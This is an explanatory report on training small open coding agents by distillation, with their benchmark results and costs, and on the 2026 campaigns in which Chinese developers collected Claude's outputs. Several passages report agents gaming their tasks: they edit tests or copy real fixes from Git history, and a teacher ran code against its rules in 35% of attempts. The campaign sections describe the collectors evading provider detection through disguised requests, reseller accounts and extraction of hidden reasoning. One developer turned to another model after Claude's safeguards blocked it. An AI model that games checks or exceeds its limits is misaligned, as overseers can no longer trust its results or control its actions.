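*WorkFactory* (2026) also supports the idea that students pick up a teacher's working habits. It trained students on 30,000 matched office tasks with either GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the teacher. GLM-5.3 took more turns and made more tool calls, and so did its student on new tasks. Both students were far better than the base model.

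Yang and colleagues' result does not fit the common alternative explanation that strong teachers' traces are too hard for small students to imitate. Claude's trajectories were the shortest and among the easiest to imitate, with a final training loss of 0.063, compared with 0.183 for DeepSeek's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a strong teacher's traces can be too long, too complex or too different in style for a small student. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) recommends, for the same reason, choosing answers that fit the student's current state.

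Yang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's text was hard to imitate because it contained behaviour the student lacked. The loss alone isn't enough to show this, because it also includes the teacher's unpredictability, as in the `git` example. If a teacher wrote at random, the loss would be very high, but the student would learn nothing from the text.

The result also depends on the student. The students in both teacher comparisons were all Qwen3 models, which could do almost none of these tasks before distillation. *Tmax* (2026) found that SFT on trajectories from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model helped Qwen3-8B but made the newer Qwen3.5-9B worse.

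Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMaster*, found a similar limit and overcame it without changing the teacher. Training Qwen3.5-9B on 512 successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 only from 25.5% to 26.6%. GPT-6 Astra then studied the trajectories, wrote working instructions for the teacher and selected 512 of the teacher's new attempts for training. The student trained on these reached 35.6%. In one task, the teacher had to repair a program that sometimes froze when it ran on four parallel workers. With the instructions, it tested the repair with one, two and eight workers as well as the four it had tried without them.

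Some of that gain may be specific to the test, because GPT-6 Astra received the students' evaluation results between rounds. Still, the gain over ordinary imitation ranged from 1.4 to 9.0 points across all six combinations of student and task type.

### What frontier outputs are worth to a small builder

A small team that wants a terminal agent has little reason to pay for Claude's trajectories on routine tasks, because DeepSeek-V3.2 is free to download and Qwen3 performed better when trained on its trajectories. On their project page, Yang and colleagues advise choosing a teacher for how it checks its work instead of its benchmark score. If a team already has access to a stronger model, it should at least prompt that model to inspect and verify, and it should discard the shortest trajectories.

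The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of teacher. Qwen3-32B scored 24.3% after training on 15,000 Terminal-Lego trajectories, but between 17.2% and 19.9% after training on each of three samples of the same size from Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal dataset. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the teacher for both datasets. Raoof and colleagues tried 95 sources of tasks with a single teacher, and their students' scores on software bug tasks ranged from 0% to 32%.

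Frontier models can be more useful for creating and selecting tasks than for generating trajectories. Claude wrote the Terminal-Lego tasks, and GPT-6 Astra designed the lessons in *AutoMaster*. Raoof and colleagues used GPT-5 only to select tasks on which it wrote long responses, and their student scored about three points higher on average than with randomly selected tasks. A team that uses a closed model this way still depends on it, but needs far less of its output than if the model generated every trajectory.

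Frontier trajectories should be most valuable where cheaper teachers fail. Lambert expects them to help most when a developer enters a new field in which the leading American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of good examples. *SWE-growth* (2026) shows that targeting tasks the student fails can help even with a weak teacher. It combined SFT and RL, using tasks that the teacher had solved and the student had not. On 688 software tasks, the student went from 195 solved to 208, although its teacher solved only 192. A frontier model can solve many more of the tasks a student fails, but a small builder has to identify those tasks first, and needs to pay for the frontier model only on the ones an open-weight teacher can't solve.

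## Open coding agents and their distance from the frontier

A small team can now download almost everything it needs to build a coding agent: software tasks with tests, a harness, a base model, an open-weight teacher model and finished trajectories. The best-documented student models have 4 to 32 billion parameters and fix roughly 60% of the 500 Python bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The best closed models fix about 95%, and the gap is wider on harder benchmarks.

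### One recipe, from tasks to RL

*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) documents most of the distillation process. The Nvidia team published 207,489 trajectories and the agents it trained on them.

The first ingredient is a supply of bugs whose fixes a program can check. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make them from merged pull requests, which are code changes that a project's maintainers have reviewed and accepted. The software ran each project's tests on the code just before and just after a change, and kept the change only if at least one failing test now passed and no passing test broke. It kept 2,308 of 102,582 changes from 3,971 projects, or about one in 44.

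Installing the right libraries for each change usually uses the most resources. Liang and colleagues built one environment per project and quarter and reused it for every change in that period, so the whole run took 30 hours and 639 gigabytes of storage. Ahmad and colleagues avoided this step by starting from SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of more than 32,000 tasks with ready-made environments. They used about 20,000 of these tasks, in nine programming languages.

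Next, the teacher attempts the tasks. Ahmad and colleagues used two open-weight teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 with its thinking written out and Qwen3.5-122B without thinking, and ran each in two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent. Trajectories averaged about 88 turns, far more than the five steps Kang and colleagues allowed their small agents, and contained about 23,700 tokens of the teacher's own text. In OpenHands, trajectories with thinking averaged 58 turns, while those without averaged 94. The researchers attribute the shorter trajectories to thinking, but the two sets came from different models, so other differences between the teachers may be the cause.

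The filters then removed attempts that ran out of turns, changed nothing, edited the tests or misused the tools. They also removed attempts that involved "git hacking", where an agent looks in the project's Git history for the real fix and copies it. A program checked every shell command for attempts to do this.

Only 65,244 of the remaining trajectories, or 31%, fixed the bug, but the team trained on the failures too. Adding the failures raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.7% to 59.8%, and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, from 49.6% to 57.1%. The gain may come from quantity, since the full set is about three times as large as the successful subset, but either way a builder has no reason to discard the failures.

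Training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with three passes over the data. The best student started from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It improved from 51.6% to 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified. A general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size, trained on the non-thinking trajectories, improved from 22.0% to 56.0%. The gap between the two models shrank from almost 30 points to less than six, so most of the general-purpose model's gain was ability that the coding model already had.

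Ahmad and colleagues stopped at SFT. Raoof and colleagues added RL, rewarding an 8-billion-parameter model only when its code passed every test. On 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-8B fixed 5.3% before SFT. SFT on 10,000 trajectories raised this to 23.7%, and RL on another 5,000 tasks raised it to 35.7%. RL without SFT gave only 1.0%, because the original model almost never earned a reward.

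The RL tasks were competition puzzles rewritten as single Python functions, with no project to explore. Training on them still helped the agent fix real bugs, apparently because it taught the agent to look around briefly, make a change and submit it. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the RL-trained agent scored 27.9%, about the same as the 27.4% from SFT on 100,000 trajectories, though the agent trained on the larger SFT set did better on SWE-bench Verified.

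RL also depends on tests that accept correct code and reject incorrect code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a widely used set of training tasks. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix, often because it required something the issue didn't mention. About a quarter of the patches that passed were wrong.

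A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 512 audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the same model trained on 512 original tasks of equal difficulty. It also scored 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, the usual shortcut, brought no such gain.

### Distilled agents and an agent trained by RL alone

The need for working environments limits how many tasks a team can use, because many old projects no longer build. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, avoided this limit by forbidding the teacher to run any code. The teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, could read, search and edit files, but it had to find each bug by reasoning about the source. This made 150,000 tasks usable, compared with about 13,500 that had working environments. The teacher tried to run code anyway in 35%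 of attempts, which the team discarded.

The students trained first on 300,000 of these trajectories and then on about 13,000 ordinary ones with working tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the 32-billion-parameter student reached 62.2% and the 7-billion-parameter student 52.7%. Training the larger student on the second set alone gave 55.7%. The first stage made more difference on SWE-bench Multilingual, raising the score from 30.8% to 44.1%, although all the training examples were in Python.

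The teacher scored 69.6% on SWE-bench Verified. When neither model could run code, the student scored 57.7% and the teacher 59.4%. The student had learned to find bugs by reading code almost as well as its teacher, but it gained much less from running tests.

Raoof and colleagues aimed for breadth in their larger project, OpenThoughts-Agent. They trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories from GLM-4.7, using only SFT. The model's average score on seven benchmarks, which covered tasks including medical records, finance and general research questions, rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. Collecting more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. Scores rose again when they reworded the descriptions of one small group of tasks in many different ways.

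A group at Microsoft used no teacher trajectories. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with RL alone, on about 1,500 synthetic tasks and a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 processors. Their main idea was to adjust each task to the student's current ability:

1. A larger model invents a change to a real project and writes the issue, the hidden tests and a reference fix.
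2. The student attempts the task several times. If it always fails or always succeeds, the larger model rewrites the task and the student tries again.
3. About 300 tasks that the student solves roughly half the time go into a round of RL, in which it makes eight attempts per task.
4. The improved student then helps to calibrate the next 300 tasks.

Rewriting the issue description can be enough for the student to solve a task it had failed. In one task, the student never succeeded when the issue left the width of an interval undefined, succeeded half the time when the issue defined it, and succeeded every time when the issue named the faulty method and the error. Over five rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% to 61.5%.

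This nearly matches Ahmad and colleagues' result with far less data, but larger models still influenced FrogNano. A larger model wrote its tasks, and Alibaba distilled its small Qwen3 models and may have done the same with Qwen3.5. The base model scored only 8.3% in an elaborate harness but 37.2% in a simple one with tools similar to those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Kim and colleagues suspect that the base model had seen similar interactions during post-training, though its public documentation does not confirm this.

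A developer with more money can train on agent trajectories earlier, before SFT. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) added a midtraining stage of 500 billion tokens to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model. Most of the text came from real software projects, and 10% was agent trajectories, including those of Ludwig and colleagues. After identical SFT, the model scored 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified with midtraining and 60.7% without it.

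Most of that kind of gain came from the trajectories. In a smaller experiment with 100 billion tokens, midtraining on natural data alone added 0.8 points, while the mixture with trajectories added 3.8. The same project found that training on tool outputs, which Kang and colleagues had excluded from the loss, lowered a student's score from 37.8% to 27.5%.

The table compares the five projects. Arrows show scores before and after each project's training, except for Nvidia's midtraining, where they show scores after the same SFT without and with midtraining.

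| Project | Student | Teacher | Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-SWE-Traces | Qwen3-Coder, 30B | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B | SFT, 207,489 trajectories | 51.6 → 61.7 | 28.4 → 36.8 |
| SWE-HERO | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | SFT, 313,000 trajectories | 62.2 | Not reported |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | Qwen3, 32B | GLM-4.7 | SFT, 100,000 trajectories | 29.1 → 54.0 | Not reported |
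| FrogNano | Qwen3.5, 4B | None | RL, about 1,500 tasks | 39.4 → 61.5 | 37.6 |
| Nvidia midtraining | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | Several | 500B tokens, then SFT | 60.7 → 64.5 | 32.0 → 35.5 |

Four of the five gains came at least partly from distillation, and one came from RL. The scores after training vary much less than the methods do. These scores don't show which method is better, because the base models differ in age and quality.

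### Student, teacher and frontier on the same tests

Ahmad and colleagues report the scores of the base model, the student, both teachers and several closed models from late 2025. The last row adds the highest scores found for Claude models in 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions lists 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified, a score taken from the independent leaderboard vals.ai. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* lists 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

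| Model | Role | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Base | 51.6 | 28.4 |
| Open-SWE-Agent | Student | 61.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Teacher | 72.0 | 53.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Teacher | 80.2 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed, November 2025 | 80.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 / 5.2 | Closed, 2026 | 95.0 | 93.0 |

The student worked best with thinking turned off, so the fairest comparison is with Qwen3.5-122B, the teacher that also worked best that way. Training closed half of the gap between them on SWE-bench Verified but only a third on the harder SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where the base model had been weak, the student improved from 33.5% to 57.1%, closing about two-thirds of the gap. Distillation seems to have worked best on ordinary bug fixing in languages that the base model had too little training in.

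The frontier is much further away. The student fails 63% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, about nine times as many as Claude Fable 5.2, which fails 7%. The gap is also large on the terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where FrogNano scored 31.1% and Raoof and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student scored 26.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer Claude models have since replaced, has an official score of 62.9%.

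The distance looks smaller when measured in time. MiniMax-M2.5 came out in February 2026 and nearly matched Claude Opus 4.5, then three months old, on SWE-bench Verified. Small students are further behind. The 36.8% score on SWE-bench Pro falls between two results from 2025. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reported 23.3% for the best model when the test came out, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 43.3% late that year. Kim and colleagues consider FrogNano level with models that are a year older and range from 32 billion to more than 100 billion parameters.

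Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes open models' lag behind the frontier as roughly constant, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. But when the frontier moves faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in points. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% six months later. Morph, a vendor that tracks these scores, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is about the same size as these students, at 61.7% in September 2026. That was higher than GPT-5.2's score from nine months earlier but almost 19 points below Fable 5's.

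Qwen3.8-27B also beat the Open-SWE-Traces student by 25 points, three times the student's gain from training on 207,489 trajectories. Developers may therefore gain more by switching to a newer base model than by distilling further into an old one, which fits the Berkeley team's 2023 argument.

### Long tasks, private code and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of frontier models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the benchmark's issues and fixes have leaked into training data and that some of its tests are faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but Zhang and colleagues cite a later OpenAI audit that estimated about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

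If that estimate applies to the version Anthropic used, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about three-quarters of the broken ones to score 93%. It could do so where the tests are too lenient, but where they check for unstated details, it would need to have seen the fix or guessed what the maintainers wanted. Scores near the top may therefore partly measure familiarity with well-known projects, and the student's disadvantage in real work could be smaller or larger than it appears in the table.

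Another problem is that agents can copy fixes from a test project's later history. Ludwig and colleagues deleted that history before testing their student models, but for most of the rival agents in their comparison, it is unclear from the published scores whether anyone did the same.

The choice of harness can change a score as much as training does. Digital Applied (2026) reports a 17.3-point difference on SWE-bench Pro between a vendor's own setup and a standardised one. Small student models are especially sensitive to the harness. Before midtraining, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 59.7% in OpenHands and averaged 45.8% in five other harnesses. Midtraining on trajectories from more than ten harnesses raised that average by 13.2 points to 59.0%, compared with a gain of 3.8 points in OpenHands. FrogNano's score fell from 61.5% to 56.4% in a harness it had never used.

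Newer tests separate models that looked similar on older ones. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a change as well as whether it works. Six models that had scored between 47% and 55% on the previous version scored between 24% and 46% on the new one, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that open models have a lot of room to improve.

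The gap between open coding agents and the frontier depends most on how long and how new the tasks are. Singhal and colleagues also trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which scored 74.3% on SWE-bench Verified, about as well as the best open-weight models of 2025. It scored only 15.7% on DeepSWE, a set of long tasks written from scratch. The drop reflects the tasks' length and difficulty, as well as the fact that the model could not have memorized the fixes, since none are public. Midtraining raised the DeepSWE score from 11.7%, but most of the tasks remained unsolved.

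Private code is hard for frontier models as well. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from companies' unpublished software, such as billing and tax calculations. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. A student trained on public projects might do far worse than frontier models on such tasks, or the gap might shrink because no model has seen the code.

The students' failures suggest that they do worse on longer tasks because their mistakes compound. Kim and colleagues attributed 91% of FrogNano's failures on SWE-bench Verified to poor reasoning and 7% to stopping too early. In most cases, it never fixed the reported problem, usually because it blamed the wrong part of the code or misread the request. It once read "-1 hour 30 minutes" as minus 60 plus 30 minutes instead of minus 90. In one harness, Ahmad and colleagues' student looped until it ran out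 of turns in 5–10% of its runs.

### What the agent costs

Open-SWE-Traces is also a convenient basis for a bill. Ahmad and colleagues report 6.8 billion tokens of teacher text. Their turn counts imply that this covers about 287,000 trajectories, more than they published, so it may include some that they later discarded. With MiniMax M3, a successor to one of the teachers, at $1.10 per million output tokens according to Morph, the teacher's text costs

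287,000 trajectories × 23,700 tokens × $1.10 per million ≈ $7,500

This leaves out the larger part of an API bill, which is input. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. Suppose a conversation grows steadily to 60,000 tokens over 88 turns, averaging 30,000. The model then processes about 2.6 million input tokens per trajectory, over 100 times as many as it generates. Providers charge much less for text they have already cached, but the volume is still very large.

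Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices from September as $50 per million tokens for output, $1 for rereading cached text and $12.50 for storing new text. The table uses the same price ratios to estimate MiniMax M3's other prices from its output price. It also treats both teachers' trajectories as equally long, although GPT-6 Astra is unusually concise and might cost less.

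| Item | Tokens | MiniMax M3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the teacher writes | 6.8 billion | $7,500 | $340,000 |
| New text in the conversation | 17 billion | $4,700 | $215,000 |
| Cached text, reread at every turn | 758 billion | $16,700 | $758,000 |
| Total | | $29,000 | $1.3 million |

The closed teacher costs about 45 times as much, and it comes with terms of service and hidden reasoning.

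Fine-tuning is cheaper than generating the data. Raoof and colleagues used 160 processor-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model for seven passes over 10,000 trajectories. At the same rate, three passes over the 207,489 trajectories in Open-SWE-Traces would take about 1,400 processor-hours. Those trajectories can be up to four times as long as the ones Raoof and colleagues used, so 4,300 processor-hours is a more cautious guess, which would cost $8,600 at two dollars an hour. Their main RL run, which used 24 A100 processors for 46 hours, would add about $2,200.

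The whole project then costs about $40,000 with an open-weight teacher, or $11,000 for a builder who downloads the finished trajectories. Neither figure includes salaries, the machines that run the projects' tests, or failed experiments. Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 trial experiments to find their recipe. If each took 160 hours, those trials alone would have cost $32,000, an expense that a team copying the recipe avoids.

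Skipping pretraining saves far more. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model cost about $2.3 million at the same hourly price, nearly 60 times the $40,000 bill and more than 200 times the $11,000 one. The builder doesn't pay for the teacher's training either. Epoch AI cites an estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 2.8 million hours to do this, at a cost of $5.6 million.

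So the agent is cheap because other companies have already paid for most of its development. Epoch AI tentatively judges that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability severalfold but probably not tenfold, with much larger savings for narrow skills such as the bug fixing in these projects. It also notes that developers change their minds about releasing their models, and that Alibaba, which made the base models for four of the five projects, has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. If it did, the recipes would still work on the models that are already public, but the resulting models would fall further behind with each new frontier model.

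## The 2026 campaigns to collect Claude's outputs

Chinese companies made most of the downloadable teacher models used to train the open coding agents. During 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused eight Chinese developers of training models on the outputs of closed American ones, especially Claude. Anthropic alone counted about 200 million exchanges, but its logs are private. One of the government's claims cannot be right as written.

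### OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek

OpenAI began complaining privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). That April, the US House Select Committee on China judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. OpenAI wrote in a memo to the committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to disguise its requests. OpenAI also published the memo, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

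DeepSeek's pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which could innocently explain any resemblance to ChatGPT but not the disguised requests. Only OpenAI has the records of those requests.

### Anthropic's counts

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic published a far more detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including the same three.

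All the counts in the table are minimums. The last column shows each September count divided by the number of days in its period, which is 92 for May to July.

| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
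| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | n/a | n/a |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | n/a | n/a |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the September total of 190 million. Its campaign peaked at nearly 3 million requests in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 850 per account.

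When the teacher works as an agent, every turn is a separate request, so one trajectory takes many exchanges. The trajectories in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces averaged 88 turns. At that length, the 16 million exchanges in the February report would make about 180,000 trajectories, slightly fewer than Nvidia published, and Alibaba's 151 million would make about 1.7 million.

But many of the exchanges had other purposes. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been passing some of its customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and returning the replies as if Kimi had written them. DeepSeek did the same to some customers who used its models through coding tools. Anthropic says that Moonshot kept at least some of its customers' exchanges for training, so the rest may have served only to answer customers. Zhipu's count includes over 3 million exchanges from ten days in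 June, most of which it used to clean text it had already collected.

The increase from 16 million to 190 million is a poor measure of growth, because the February report gives no period for its counts and Anthropic may also have become better at spotting the traffic.

### What the developers wanted

All three campaigns in the February report targeted Claude's abilities as an agent, including tool use and coding. Moonshot also wanted examples of computer use and image analysis. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Alibaba later focused on software engineering, long tasks and kernels, the low-level programs that make AI processors run efficiently.

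Claude's reasoning was the other main target. In the earlier campaign, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out reasoning that could have led to them. The result is a plausible reconstruction that may differ from how the model actually reached the answer. Anthropic says that by the summer, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu were collecting Claude's reasoning in bulk, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained some of the hidden reasoning text that customers normally see only in summary.

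Several developers used Claude as a grader. DeepSeek had it mark answers against lists of criteria to produce rewards for RL. Xiaomi had it judge the quality of answers. Zhipu had it filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests, as some of the open projects had done with frontier models.

Zhipu also wanted to give its models hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3. Its researchers built exercises from public records of software flaws and had another American company's best model solve them, while Claude Opus 4.6 graded the solutions. They had first tried Claude Fable but gave up on it because of its safeguards.

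Some of this work is distillation only in a loose sense. Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and internal software, and SenseTime used it to write a distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. These uses provide cheap skilled labour, but a student model learns from Claude's text only if the company also trains it on that text.

DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored subjects, which is a reasonable guess.

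### Resellers and the market in transcripts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The developers therefore went through resellers, which run large pools of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed requests for training data with ordinary customers' requests.

A fraudulent account is evidence that somebody got around the regional ban, but not that they were collecting training data, because an engineer in China who only wants help with a program also has to use a reseller. To identify data collection, Anthropic relies on the content and pattern of the requests. A prompt asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations on such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

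Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had created it to collect conversations. But reselling can be profitable in itself, so the choice of models is at most weak evidence of that purpose.

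This market makes Anthropic's counts harder to interpret. A developer that buys transcripts sends no requests, and the original exchanges look like ordinary use because that is what they were. So the counts could miss a lot of training data, even though they include many exchanges that nobody trained on.

As far as Anthropic could tell, most of the people whose conversations ended up in these collections did not know. One DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and the requests DeepSeek relayed to Claude contained working passwords for a government database. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude, including names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people.

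### The case for attribution

In February, Anthropic said it had identified each developer from network addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also fitted the company's published product plans. These details are much stronger evidence of who ran the campaigns than a large volume of traffic from China would be.

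The September report recounts more events but explains less about how Anthropic knows about them. For example, Anthropic states that Alibaba used the collected text to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it could not normally tell from API requests which model a customer later trained. Anthropic may have seen some of this directly, since Alibaba's staff were using Claude to build their training systems, but it does not say so.

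An account alone doesn't reliably identify who is behind a request. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told O'Brien of the Associated Press that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

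Anthropic also competes with the companies it names and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. In its February report, it argued that the findings strengthened the case for those restrictions. These interests are a good reason to want an outsider to check the logs, though not a reason to think Anthropic invented the campaigns. The sample prompts and summary counts it has published are not enough for anyone else to confirm the totals or the names.

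### The advisory and its dates

On 8 September, the NSA (electronic intelligence), CISA (civilian cybersecurity) and the FBI made the US government's most detailed public accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). They wrote that these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

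The agencies evidently had sources other than Anthropic, because they covered other providers' models and named StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, and the agencies do not disclose their sources, so the two accounts may be based on the same evidence where they agree.

The advisory's claims about DeepSeek have a problem with dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The table lists most of these models in order of release, alongside R1 and V3.

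| Released | Model |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o |
| December 2024 | **DeepSeek-V3** |
| January 2025 | **DeepSeek-R1** |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to train the original version. GPT-5 and the last two Claude models came out after mid-2025, when the stated period ends. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant the later versions. In that case the list could be broadly right and the period wrong.

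The only models on the list that could have been teachers for the original R1 are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model. None of these wrote long reasoning, and the list omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious American teacher for a reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4o's answers for writing or factual questions. But the list doesn't support the popular idea that R1 learned to reason from an American model, and none of the Claude versions it names could have been R1's source.

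The list for Moonshot also has oddities. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, and it names one Google image model twice, the second time by its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic doesn't mention this in its September report. It says only one distillation case involved a model of that class, and the only such attempt it describes is Zhipu's. Either the agencies know of something Anthropic left out, or one of the accounts is wrong.

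Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers the advisory's sharpest remark to be its criticism of DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had given that figure only for V3's official training run, not for the full cost of developing the model.

### The House committees' report

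On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees announced a joint report in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). According to the House Homeland Security Committee, one of the report's five findings is that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

The committees collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, about those companies' use of Chinese models. Testing that claim was not their main aim. On distillation, they cite the September advisory, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) notes that they also received classified briefings. A classified annex may contain more, but what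 they published on distillation adds little to what the agencies had already said.

Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, and some American companies build products on them. Airbnb runs an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. If Moonshot trained that model on Claude's outputs, American programmers who use Composer 2 may be using some of what it learned from them.

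The committees also cite a Forbes report that American data companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese developers. The committees did not confirm the figure. If it is roughly right, Chinese developers also have a large legal source of American expertise.

### China's replies and the public record

China's government has both denied the accusation and defended distillation. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a White House memo that blamed mainly Chinese actors for the campaigns. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments. Reuters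 disclosed the exchange in a November investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

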